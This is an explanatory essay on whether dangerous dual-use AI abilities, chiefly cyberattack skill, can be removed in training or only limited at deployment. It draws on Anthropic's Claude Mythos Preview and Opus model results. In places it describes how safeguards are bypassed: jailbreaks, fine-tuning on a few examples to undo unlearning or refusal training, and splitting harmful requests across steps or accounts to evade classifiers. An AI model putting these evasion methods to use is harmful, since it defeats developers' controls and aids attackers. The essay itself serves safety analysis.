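# Whether Dual-Use AI Capabilities Can Be Restricted in Training or Only at Deployment

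## The common-cause argument and the points at which a capability can be restricted

A dual-use capability of an AI model is an ability that people can use for legitimate work or for serious harm. The usual example comes from software security. Suppose a program copies a visitor's input into a block of memory without checking the input's length. Someone who reads the code closely will notice that a long enough input spills into neighbouring memory and can change what the program does next. The program's owner and an intruder do the same work to find this flaw, but the owner can then add the missing check, while the intruder can write an input that takes over the machine.

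Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do much of this work. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives an example from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and others that nobody had planted. The competitors were building tools for defence, but their findings would have been as useful to an attacker.

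Developers can restrict a dangerous AI ability in training or at deployment. A training-time restriction changes the data, the training process or the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's answers) so that the model lacks the ability. A deployment-time restriction leaves the ability in the model but limits who may use it or for what. According to the common-cause argument, the same general skill produces both the beneficial and the dangerous ability, so training cannot remove one without the other and the limits have to come at deployment. Critics cite experiments in which training removed dangerous knowledge with little loss of other abilities, and they point out that users have gotten past deployment controls. Much of the dispute is about entanglement, the degree to which reducing a dangerous ability also reduces beneficial ones.

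### How developers make and serve a model

Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or audio. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The model gains much of its knowledge at this stage, about virology as well as programming languages. In later training, called post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters and a chat interface, and deploy it. Usually it runs on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests without receiving the weights. Some developers instead publish the weights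 of their models, called open-weight models, so that anyone can run and retrain them.

| Control | Where it acts | What happens | Is the ability still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Developers take documents or passages on a dangerous subject out of the data | No, if the filter caught nearly everything and the model cannot infer the rest |
| Unlearning | On a finished model | Further training aims to remove particular knowledge | Often yes, in a weakened form |
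| Refusal training | Post-training | The model learns to decline certain requests although it could fulfil them | Yes |
| Safety classifier | Deployment | A separate, usually smaller model screens requests and answers and blocks some of them | Yes |
| Access tier | Deployment | Users who meet stated conditions, such as verified identity or employer, get a wider level of permitted use | Yes |
| Monitoring | Deployment | The developer looks for patterns of misuse across requests and can close accounts | Yes |
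| Usage policy | Deployment | Written terms forbid certain uses | Yes |

Establishing whether an ability is "still in the weights" is harder than the table suggests. Researchers say a method has removed knowledge if relearning it takes about as much training as learning it the first time, and has only suppressed it if a little further training brings it back. Unlearning aims at removal but often falls short. Developers choose a "forget set" of examples whose influence they want gone and a "retain set" whose influence they want to keep, then train the model on both. *International AI Safety Report*, an update on technical safeguards by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), describes several experiments in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. Data filtering has a different weakness. *Position*, a paper by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) on controlling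 what models can do, points out that a filter must find almost every passage that contributes to the unwanted capability, and that a developer who discovers a gap after training has to train again.

Refusal training happens during training and changes the model's weights, but it leaves the ability in place. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states that safety training of this kind alters surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities. Retraining on a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs is sometimes enough to undo it. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, needs no retraining. For the question of where a restriction can hold, refusal training therefore belongs with the deployment controls.

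A more recent method explicitly combines restriction in training with restriction at deployment. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to produce hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse without it. The software that serves the model adds the marker, and a user who pastes it into a request gets a refusal. Training creates the restriction, but whoever runs the server can lift it. With an open-weight model, that would be anyone who runs a copy.

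The controls in the lower half of the table also have weaknesses. Users can get past a classifier by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps or spreading those steps over several accounts. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that even an unsplit cybersecurity request is hard to judge, because malicious intent often shows only in who is acting and against what target. Monitoring helps with slower abuse, such as an account that sends many questions in an hour about increasingly specific ways to exploit a flaw. A usage policy does not technically prevent misuse, and it depends on monitoring to find the people who break it.

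### Four premises

The common-cause argument is clearer as four claims than as the single claim people often present, because evidence against one can leave the others unaffected.

1. One general skill, such as reasoning about code, causes both the beneficial and the dangerous ability.
2. Removing specialised knowledge of the dangerous use leaves that skill in the model.
3. Cutting back the skill costs the benefits.
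4. The same answer is harmless or harmful depending on who asks for it and why.

The common cause is easier to assert than to measure. A Frontier Model Forum report states as fact that the capability that finds a cybersecurity weakness for an attacker also lets a defender patch it first, but it offers no experiment. The way developers teach models to program gives the claim some support. A model rewarded for working code gets better at reading code in general, and Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train the cyber skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), paired benign and hazardous requests share vocabulary and syntax, and a model represents them in much the same way through its early and middle layers. The representations diverge mainly in the deeper layers. If this is right,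 the overlap explains why clumsy unlearning damages legitimate work, but a more careful method might target the layers where the representations diverge.

Several mechanisms support the second premise. A model can assemble a dangerous procedure from harmless parts. Frontier Model Forum gives the example of combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, neither of which is a problem alone. Siddiqui and colleagues call this compositional generalisation and list it as an open problem in the field. A user can also paste the missing material into the prompt. How much these mechanisms matter must depend on the subject. A model that reasons well about code may need few facts about past attacks to find a new flaw. It is less obvious that reasoning alone would supply the practical details of growing a pathogen, which people worked out in laboratories over years.

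The third premise, about how removing a capability affects a model's usefulness, is often stated too broadly. Frontier Model Forum writes that removing all dual-use content from training data would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. That is very likely true, but it is little evidence about the effect of removing a narrow slice, such as methods for making a pathogen more transmissible. The body's members also sell access to these models, so they have a commercial reason to keep abilities in. However, experiments can understate the loss. The orthogonal-boundary paper criticises earlier unlearning methods for protecting performance on generic web text while leaving exposed the benign skills closest to the dangerous ones. A test of trivia and ordinary coding would miss damage to vaccine research.

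There is some direct evidence against the third premise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a training method that confines chosen knowledge to a separable part of the weights, so that one training run yields versions with and without the capability. The experimenters tested it on tiny models, with 64 million and 254 million parameters, using Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured prediction error because models of that size cannot produce meaningful scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. The result is therefore evidence about whether separation is possible in principle, but it does not show what trade-offs separation would involve in a frontier model, especially one whose dangerous ability is a way of reasoning rather than a body of knowledge.

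The fourth premise is that whether an answer is harmful can depend on who receives it. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) asks whether a model should explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape antibodies and has broken that plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones. Both ask in the same words. Unlearning removes the answer for both of them. Refusal training makes a model respond to context, but only the context the user types, and anyone can claim to work on vaccines. Wybitul therefore argues for verifying users, and OpenAI applies a version of this in its access tiers for cybersecurity.

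This last premise supports deployment controls even if the other three are false, because it does not rely on a common cause or on entanglement. Suppose that virology shares no skill with any other subject, and that a developer can remove it from a model completely without weakening the model elsewhere. The researcher still loses the answer. Let *v* be the total value of the answer to legitimate users and *d* the expected harm if malicious users have it. Perfect removal gives a net result of 0. A verification scheme that admits a share *a* of the legitimate users and mistakenly admits a share *e* of the malicious ones gives *av* − *ed*, which is better than removal whenever *av* > *ed*.

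It also shows when the premise fails. Suppose, using invented values, that *v* = 100, *a* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05. If *d* is 1,000, verification yields 90 − 50 = 40 and is better than removal. If *d* is 10,000, it yields 90 − 500 = −410, and removal is better even though verification gives most legitimate users access. Even a small error rate may be too high for harms on the scale of a pandemic. For some content, *v* is close to zero anyway. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for context-aware unlearning, defines a dual-use concept as one that is beneficial or harmful depending on context, and it excludes concepts where merely seeking the information can be risky.

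The fourth premise also does not require every copy of the model to contain the knowledge. A developer could keep two versions, one with the virology knowledge and one without, and route each user to the version their credentials allow. *Beyond Data Filtering* suggests this use for its method. The developer then decides at deployment who gets an answer, but enforces that decision through the weights.

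### The opposing premise

Those who prefer training-time restrictions start from the premise that a restriction outside the weights fails once someone bypasses it or the weights are public. Bypasses are well documented. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite a study that crowd-sourced attacks on safeguards and collected more than 60,000 successful ones. Developers' figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show success rates falling, yet attackers with ten attempts still got through about half the time. Those figures cover prompt injection, inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, and don't measure how useful the resulting answers were to anyone planning harm. A bypass on a developer's own server is also temporary, since the developer can patch the weakness and close the account.

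When a model's weights are public, anyone can download it and run it without the classifier, the access tier or the monitoring, and no one can recall the copy. The premise is strongest for such models, but it does not favour every training-time method. Refusal training and most unlearning fail too, because anyone who has the weights can retrain them. That leaves data filtering. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that it withstands misuse of open-weight models better than unlearning does, and Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for such models. An attacker can still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or by further training, but has to have that knowledge first.

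### An invented model of the disagreement

The two sides can look at the same facts and disagree because they have different kinds of ability in mind. A toy model makes this visible. All its numbers are invented. Let *S* be the strength of the shared general skill, *h* the specialised part that only the dangerous use needs, and *b* the specialised part that only the beneficial use needs. Then

dangerous ability = *S* + *h*

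beneficial ability = *S* + *b*

and a dangerous ability above 50 counts as unacceptable. Real thresholds are vaguer. Developers mostly state them in terms of uplift, meaning what a model adds to what a user could already do with other tools, and Frontier Model Forum notes that nobody has settled how much uplift is "significant".

| | *S* | *h* | Dangerous ability at first | After deleting *h* | Further cut in *S* to reach 50 | Benefit lost |
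|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly specialised knowledge | 20 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly shared skill | 70 | 15 | 85 | 70 | 20 | 20 |

With *S* = 20 and *h* = 60, filtering out the specialised material lowers the dangerous ability to 20, below the limit of 50, without reducing the beneficial ability. With *S* = 70 and *h* = 15, the same filtering leaves the dangerous ability at 70. The developer can reach 50 only by cutting 20 points of general skill, which also lowers the beneficial ability by 20 points. In general, the beneficial ability falls by *S* − 50 when *S* exceeds 50, and does not fall otherwise.

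A test of dangerous ability alone would have scored the two models at 80 and 85, although one is easy to restrict in training and the other is not. To tell them apart, a developer has to delete the specialised part and test again. How well a training restriction works can also change over time. If general skill rises from 20 to 60 over a few generations of models, a filter that once reduced dangerous ability to 20 will leave it at 60.

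The additive model leaves out a good deal, and the omissions do not all favour one side. The dangerous use may require its specialised part, which would make the relation closer to a product, *S* × *h*. Deleting *h* would then bring the danger to zero however large *S* is, and the common-cause argument would lose much of its force. But a user can restore *h* through the prompt, and a model with a large *S* may infer part of it from what remains, so the two terms are not independent. The specialised parts can also overlap. Some of what a weapons maker needs to know about viruses is also what a vaccine maker needs to know, and where this is so, deleting *h* also removes part of *b*, which makes the first row of the table too optimistic.

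### Combining the layers

If neither kind of restriction works everywhere, developers can use both, as Siddiqui and colleagues recommend in a February 2026 paper. The paper sorts the available methods into three layers. The data layer controls what the model trains on, through filtering, careful selection or synthetic text. The learning layer changes the model's weights or internal representations. It includes refusal training, unlearning and adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training so that it learns to resist. The system layer applies to the deployed product and includes input and output filters, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and rules about which information may reach which tool.

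They argue for using all three layers (data, learning and system) because each fails in a different way. Data controls miss some of the relevant text. Further training can reverse changes made at the learning layer. System controls can sometimes give a firm guarantee, for example that a model never calls a banking tool because of an untrusted document, but they are lost when someone runs the weights independently. The data layer therefore matters most for open-weight models, while the system layer is the better guard against knowledge that a model pieces together from harmless parts. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get through both. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because publishing the weights removes every system control at once and also exposes the learning layer to retraining.

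The paper's notion of control is also hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. The paper defines capability control as a hard limit that holds in any context, unlike alignment, the training of models to follow human intentions and values, which varies with context. Its example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, which it would disallow for everyone. A context-free rule makes sense for such content but does not answer the question about antibodies, and the paper accepts that dual-use knowledge creates a conflict between safety and usefulness that absolute rules do not resolve. Adding layers adds protection, but if one of them is a data filter, it still withholds the knowledge from verified researchers.

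Siddiqui and colleagues address the common-cause argument in its bluntest form, which they call "Futility of Removal". It holds that knowledge in a large model is so diffuse that nobody can remove the hazardous part without harming general reasoning. They grant that perfect removal is difficult, but reply that making a capability harder to get at is worthwhile in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited time, money and expertise. This is a sensible reply, but it means removal is no longer the standard. Classifiers and identity checks also make misuse harder, so a filter or an unlearning method must be shown to make it harder still for the same loss of legitimate use.

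## Claude Mythos Preview and cyber skill that was not explicitly trained

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a prominent example for the common-cause argument. It could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's technical account of the testing, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching.

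Carlini and colleagues give figures for successive models on crashes and exploits (inputs or programs that use a flaw to gain unauthorised access), but not on patches, so much less measurement supports the half of the claim about patching.

### The tests

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, which tests important open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. These projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program accepts data from outside. Each model gets one run at each entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, which may only knock a service offline. At tier 5, the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next.

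| Model | Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | Crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | Full control (tier 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as either older model. The difference was larger at the most severe level, where it took control of ten programs and the older models took control of none. Ten is a low rate for 7,000 runs, but the programs were fully patched, and an attacker would make repeated attempts.

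A test on the Firefox browser gave a similar result. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and that the test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the tests, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

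The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could link many steps into one attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Mythos Preview started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

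AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker needs two separate skills, finding flaws and exploiting them, and Mythos Preview's improvement is much clearer in the second. In the Firefox test, for example, Opus 4.6 found the flaws itself but mostly failed to exploit them.

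Two related benchmarks allow a rough comparison. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time, against 67% for Opus 4.6. ExploitGym, a successor to CyberGym, is harder because the model has to use a known flaw to run unauthorised code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 successes in 898 tasks for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6. Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect, since the ExploitGym score rose about tenfold and a score of 67% has no room to do so. The odds of success (successes divided by failures), which allow for this, rose by a factor of about 2.4 on CyberGym and about 12 on ExploitGym.

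Neither benchmark measures the search for an unknown flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks for finding flaws in source code are either too easy for current models or don't exist. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Only one of these benchmarks is explicitly about defence, which is another reason for some caution about the claim that patching improved equally.

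Epoch AI had to rely on indirect evidence of how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The increase could reflect a better model, but it could equally reflect the money spent on searching, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage. The code library curl was a harder test, because it is heavily audited and its maintainers reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

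A gain in exploitation alone is enough to help an attacker, because many attacks don't require finding a new flaw. When a developer publishes a patch, the change to the code reveals where the flaw was, and computers that have not yet installed the patch remain vulnerable. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* on a test using 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows. The model produced eight distinct exploits, each in under six hours and for about $2,000.

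Writing exploits also helps defenders, so it is difficult to label finding flaws as the safe skill and exploiting them as the dangerous one. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked harmless from the code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit, which revealed that the protection did not cover that code. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so an overworked maintainer knows to fix it first.

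Opus 4.6 fits poorly with the strongest version of the common-cause argument. In March 2026 Anthropic described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so for one generation of models a developer could have much of the benefit with little of the most dangerous skill. One month later a more capable model had both. This is consistent with exploitation needing either more of the same general skill or something extra that the newer model had learned.

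### The sceptics

Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advance was smaller than Anthropic suggested. His company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding flaws. It gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the advantage comes from the system built around a model, including the security expertise built into that system, rather than from the model itself.

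The main reply is that those models had help. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, AISLE told them which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, and gave them hints, whereas Mythos Preview had worked through whole projects. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the small models recognised all 18 flawed samples but also flagged 12 of 18 sound ones. At those rates, a search through 1,000 pieces of code with one real flaw would report that flaw along with about 666 false ones. By contrast, outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software and confirmed 90.6% as real, according to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*.

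Fort replied that the experiment with small models was a toy, and that Mythos Preview should be compared with his company's full system. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. These counts leave out undisclosed flaws and depend on how much each company spent. But together with the curl case, they make a reasonable argument that Mythos Preview was no great leap in finding flaws. This argument does little to weaken the evidence that it was better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview gained full code execution with 21 of them, and no other model given the same tools did so with any.

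Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to scan the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept the model from exploiting any of them remotely. It succeeded only in attacks that start from an ordinary user account on the machine.

### Whether an untrained skill can be removed

It may still be possible to train away a skill that nobody deliberately trained. "Not explicitly trained" describes what Anthropic aimed for, and a model can learn a great deal from its data that no one intended. Anthropic lists the data sources as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. It mentions cleaning and filtering the data, but not removing security material.

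Some of that material clearly reached the model. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs of the attack. They also tested it on unreported flaws, where it could not have memorised the answer but could still have used memorised methods. One FreeBSD exploit used return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already present in the machine. Carlini and colleagues call this a well-understood technique, and they attribute language models' success partly to an encyclopaedic knowledge of past bugs. Nobody knows how well the model would have done if it had needed to invent such techniques.

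A developer could test whether exploiting and patching are separable in training by training two models the same way, except that one sees no security text, and then comparing them on both tasks. If the filtered model still wrote exploits, that would strongly support the second premise of the common-cause argument, that removing specialised knowledge leaves the skill in place. If it could no longer write exploits but still patched well, the two uses would be separable in training. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill includes no such comparison. Anthropic later decided to leave cyber tasks out of the training of some Opus models, which is closer to this test.

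The experiment would be hard to run cleanly, because ordinary code contains security material. The public history of a project like Linux records its security fixes, often with an explanation of what was wrong. A model learns from these records how flaws arise and how programmers repair them, so filtering them all out would probably make it worse at patching. Exploit walkthroughs and attack tools are easier to recognise, and removing them might hurt defenders less. The result would depend heavily on which material the filter removed.

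Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that the leap instead came from Anthropic training the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning. Attacks suit that method because a program can check whether they succeeded. He points out that the model's scores rose far more on cyber tasks than on most others, as usually happens with targeted training. If he is right, a developer could avoid much of the danger by leaving those tasks out of training. But he has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative, and it contradicts a direct statement from Anthropic.

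Even without targeted training, a moderate general improvement can look like the sudden arrival of a new skill. As a hypothetical example, suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes about 0.6% of exploits, since 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes about 35%.

The same arithmetic gives some support to restriction in training, because a small loss of general skill could remove most of the dangerous ability. If a filter lowered the success rate from 90% to 80% a step, the model would complete only about 11% of exploits, while its success rate on one-step tasks would still be 80%. The gain would be fragile, though, because attackers can retry a failed step, and the next generation of models might regain the lost ten percentage points.

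### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview at deployment. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

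The terms limited partners to defensive cybersecurity work. Classifiers monitored prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and common uses such as looking for flaws. They did not block any of these uses, because the partners needed to do much of this work. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones. Until then, protection depended mainly on choosing the right partners. The fourth premise, that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it, supports this approach.

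Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders eventually, as fuzzing tools did despite early fears that they would mainly help attackers. They think attackers could gain more in the short term, since an attacker needs only one working exploit while defenders must write and test patches, then install them everywhere. If only defenders have the model at first, they can fix flaws before anyone else can use it to find them.

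How much that head start helps depends on how many flaws people can patch before it ends. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects it scanned itself, and they had patched 75, or about 14%. Anthropic noted that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun and that its count probably missed some patches. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

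Anthropic also expected the head start to be short. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. It could vet 50 partners individually, but not hundreds of thousands, and each expansion of access raises the chance of admitting someone who means harm. On 6 October 2026, it opened a three-tier access programme for which security professionals can apply, and announced that Glasswing's members would move into one of the tiers. By then it had also released Claude Fable 5, a later model with classifiers that redirect cyber requests to a weaker model.

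## Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and leaving cyber tasks out of training

After Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried two ways of limiting cyber skill in the models it sells to the general public. It tried to reduce the skill while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, it avoided any training on cyber tasks. The first approach can show whether a developer can reduce one ability without damaging related ones, while the second can show how much cyber skill rises without that training as a model gets better at everything else.

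### What Anthropic disclosed

When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which presumably means reducing cyber skill more than other skills. Anthropic did not say whether it had filtered the training data, changed what reinforcement learning rewarded, or used some form of unlearning. The announcement contains no estimate of the effect, and the word "experimented" leaves open whether the efforts worked.

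The cyber section of the Opus 4.8 system card, published on 28 May, does not mention leaving cyber tasks out of training. Two months later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5* stated that Anthropic had intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic also says it did not deliberately train Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released between the two, on cybersecurity tasks.

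Anthropic does not define "cyber task". The term probably refers to reinforcement learning exercises in which a model attempts an attack or searches for flaws and a program checks the result. But ordinary programming exercises can also involve repairing unsafe memory handling, and Anthropic has not said whether those count.

The policy also seems to cover training tasks but not text. Anthropic describes the training data of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in much the same general terms as that of Mythos Preview, and again does not mention removing security material. Opus 5 was therefore probably trained on published exploit walkthroughs, as Mythos Preview was. This makes leaving out cyber tasks a weaker measure than filtering data, and its results cannot show what a model would do if it had never been trained on such text. Anyone with the weights could also supply the missing training without much difficulty,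 so the restriction depends on Anthropic keeping them private.

### Opus 4.7 and the attempt at reduction

Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at programming, according to Anthropic, but only slightly better at cyberattacks. It succeeded 73.1% of the time on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. In the Firefox test, it wrote a full working exploit in three of 250 attempts (1.2%). Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi described Opus 4.7's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's.

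General coding skill rose and exploitation barely changed, which could mean either that the reduction worked or that the upgrade was modest and the model was not yet reliable enough to complete an exploit. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction, but it has published no such comparison.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions only leaving cyber tasks out of training, and the model's rate of full Firefox exploits rose to 8.8%. If Anthropic had stopped trying to reduce the skill, part of the rise could come from an ability it had previously suppressed. But on the OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest severity grade on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never got above the third-highest. Anthropic calls the two models roughly equivalent on that test. Even compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence about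 entanglement in either direction.

### Results without training on cyber tasks

Opus 5 is more informative because its cyber scores changed so much. The table gives Anthropic's results with safeguards switched off. The version of OSS-Fuzz used here has about 830 entry points from 228 projects, each with at least one input known to cause a crash. ExploitBench also scores each attempt out of 16 for the steps it completes toward a full exploit.

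| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | not reported | 38.5% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with full control | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

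The table's OSS-Fuzz figure for Opus 4.8 is uncertain. In the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, Anthropic gives 38.5% as the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 scored. In the Sonnet 5 card, it gives 38.5% as the share on which the model failed to score, which would mean it scored on 61.5%. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 under either reading.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 caused crashes on almost the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 took full control of 13 programs and Opus 5 of only 4. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying flaws but weaker at developing exploits. In 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits and Mythos 5 132.

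Exploitation improved far more than flaw-finding between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, though it still lagged behind Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 had produced 2 full exploits. On Firefox, the count rose from 22 to 131 out of 250. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train either Opus model for exploitation and tried to avoid training that would have helped. The improvement therefore supports the first premise of the common-cause argument, that one general skill produces both the ability to find flaws and the ability to exploit them, better than anything Anthropic published about Mythos Preview, although this support depends on the company's account of its own training.

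Sonnet 5 had more mixed results. It triggered 52.7% of the flaws in CyberGym, down from 65.2% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. On OSS-Fuzz, which gives no hints about where the flaw is, it scored on 54.5% of targets, up from 31.6%. The CyberGym score may have fallen because Sonnet 4.6 had practised similar tasks and Sonnet 5 had not, but Anthropic does not describe Sonnet 4.6's cyber training. The OSS-Fuzz rise is also less certain because at least one model in Anthropic's comparison ran on older supporting software.

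### How large the gap with Mythos 5 is

The OSS-Fuzz counts are small. If two models were equally likely to take full control of a program, they would split 17 successes at least as unevenly as 4 to 13 about 5% of the time. The Firefox counts, 131 full exploits against 221, are stronger statistical evidence, although the attempts are not independent. Anthropic ran five attempts on each of 50 groups of crashes, and a few easily exploited flaws can account for many successes, as they did in Mythos Preview's results.

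The size of the gap also varies by test. Mythos 5's odds of a full exploit were higher by a factor of about 1.5 on ExploitBench, 3.3 on OSS-Fuzz and 6.9 on Firefox. The time allowed seems to matter too. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task but, as thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* points out, fell behind when they had six. Small differences on this test are hard to trust because Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

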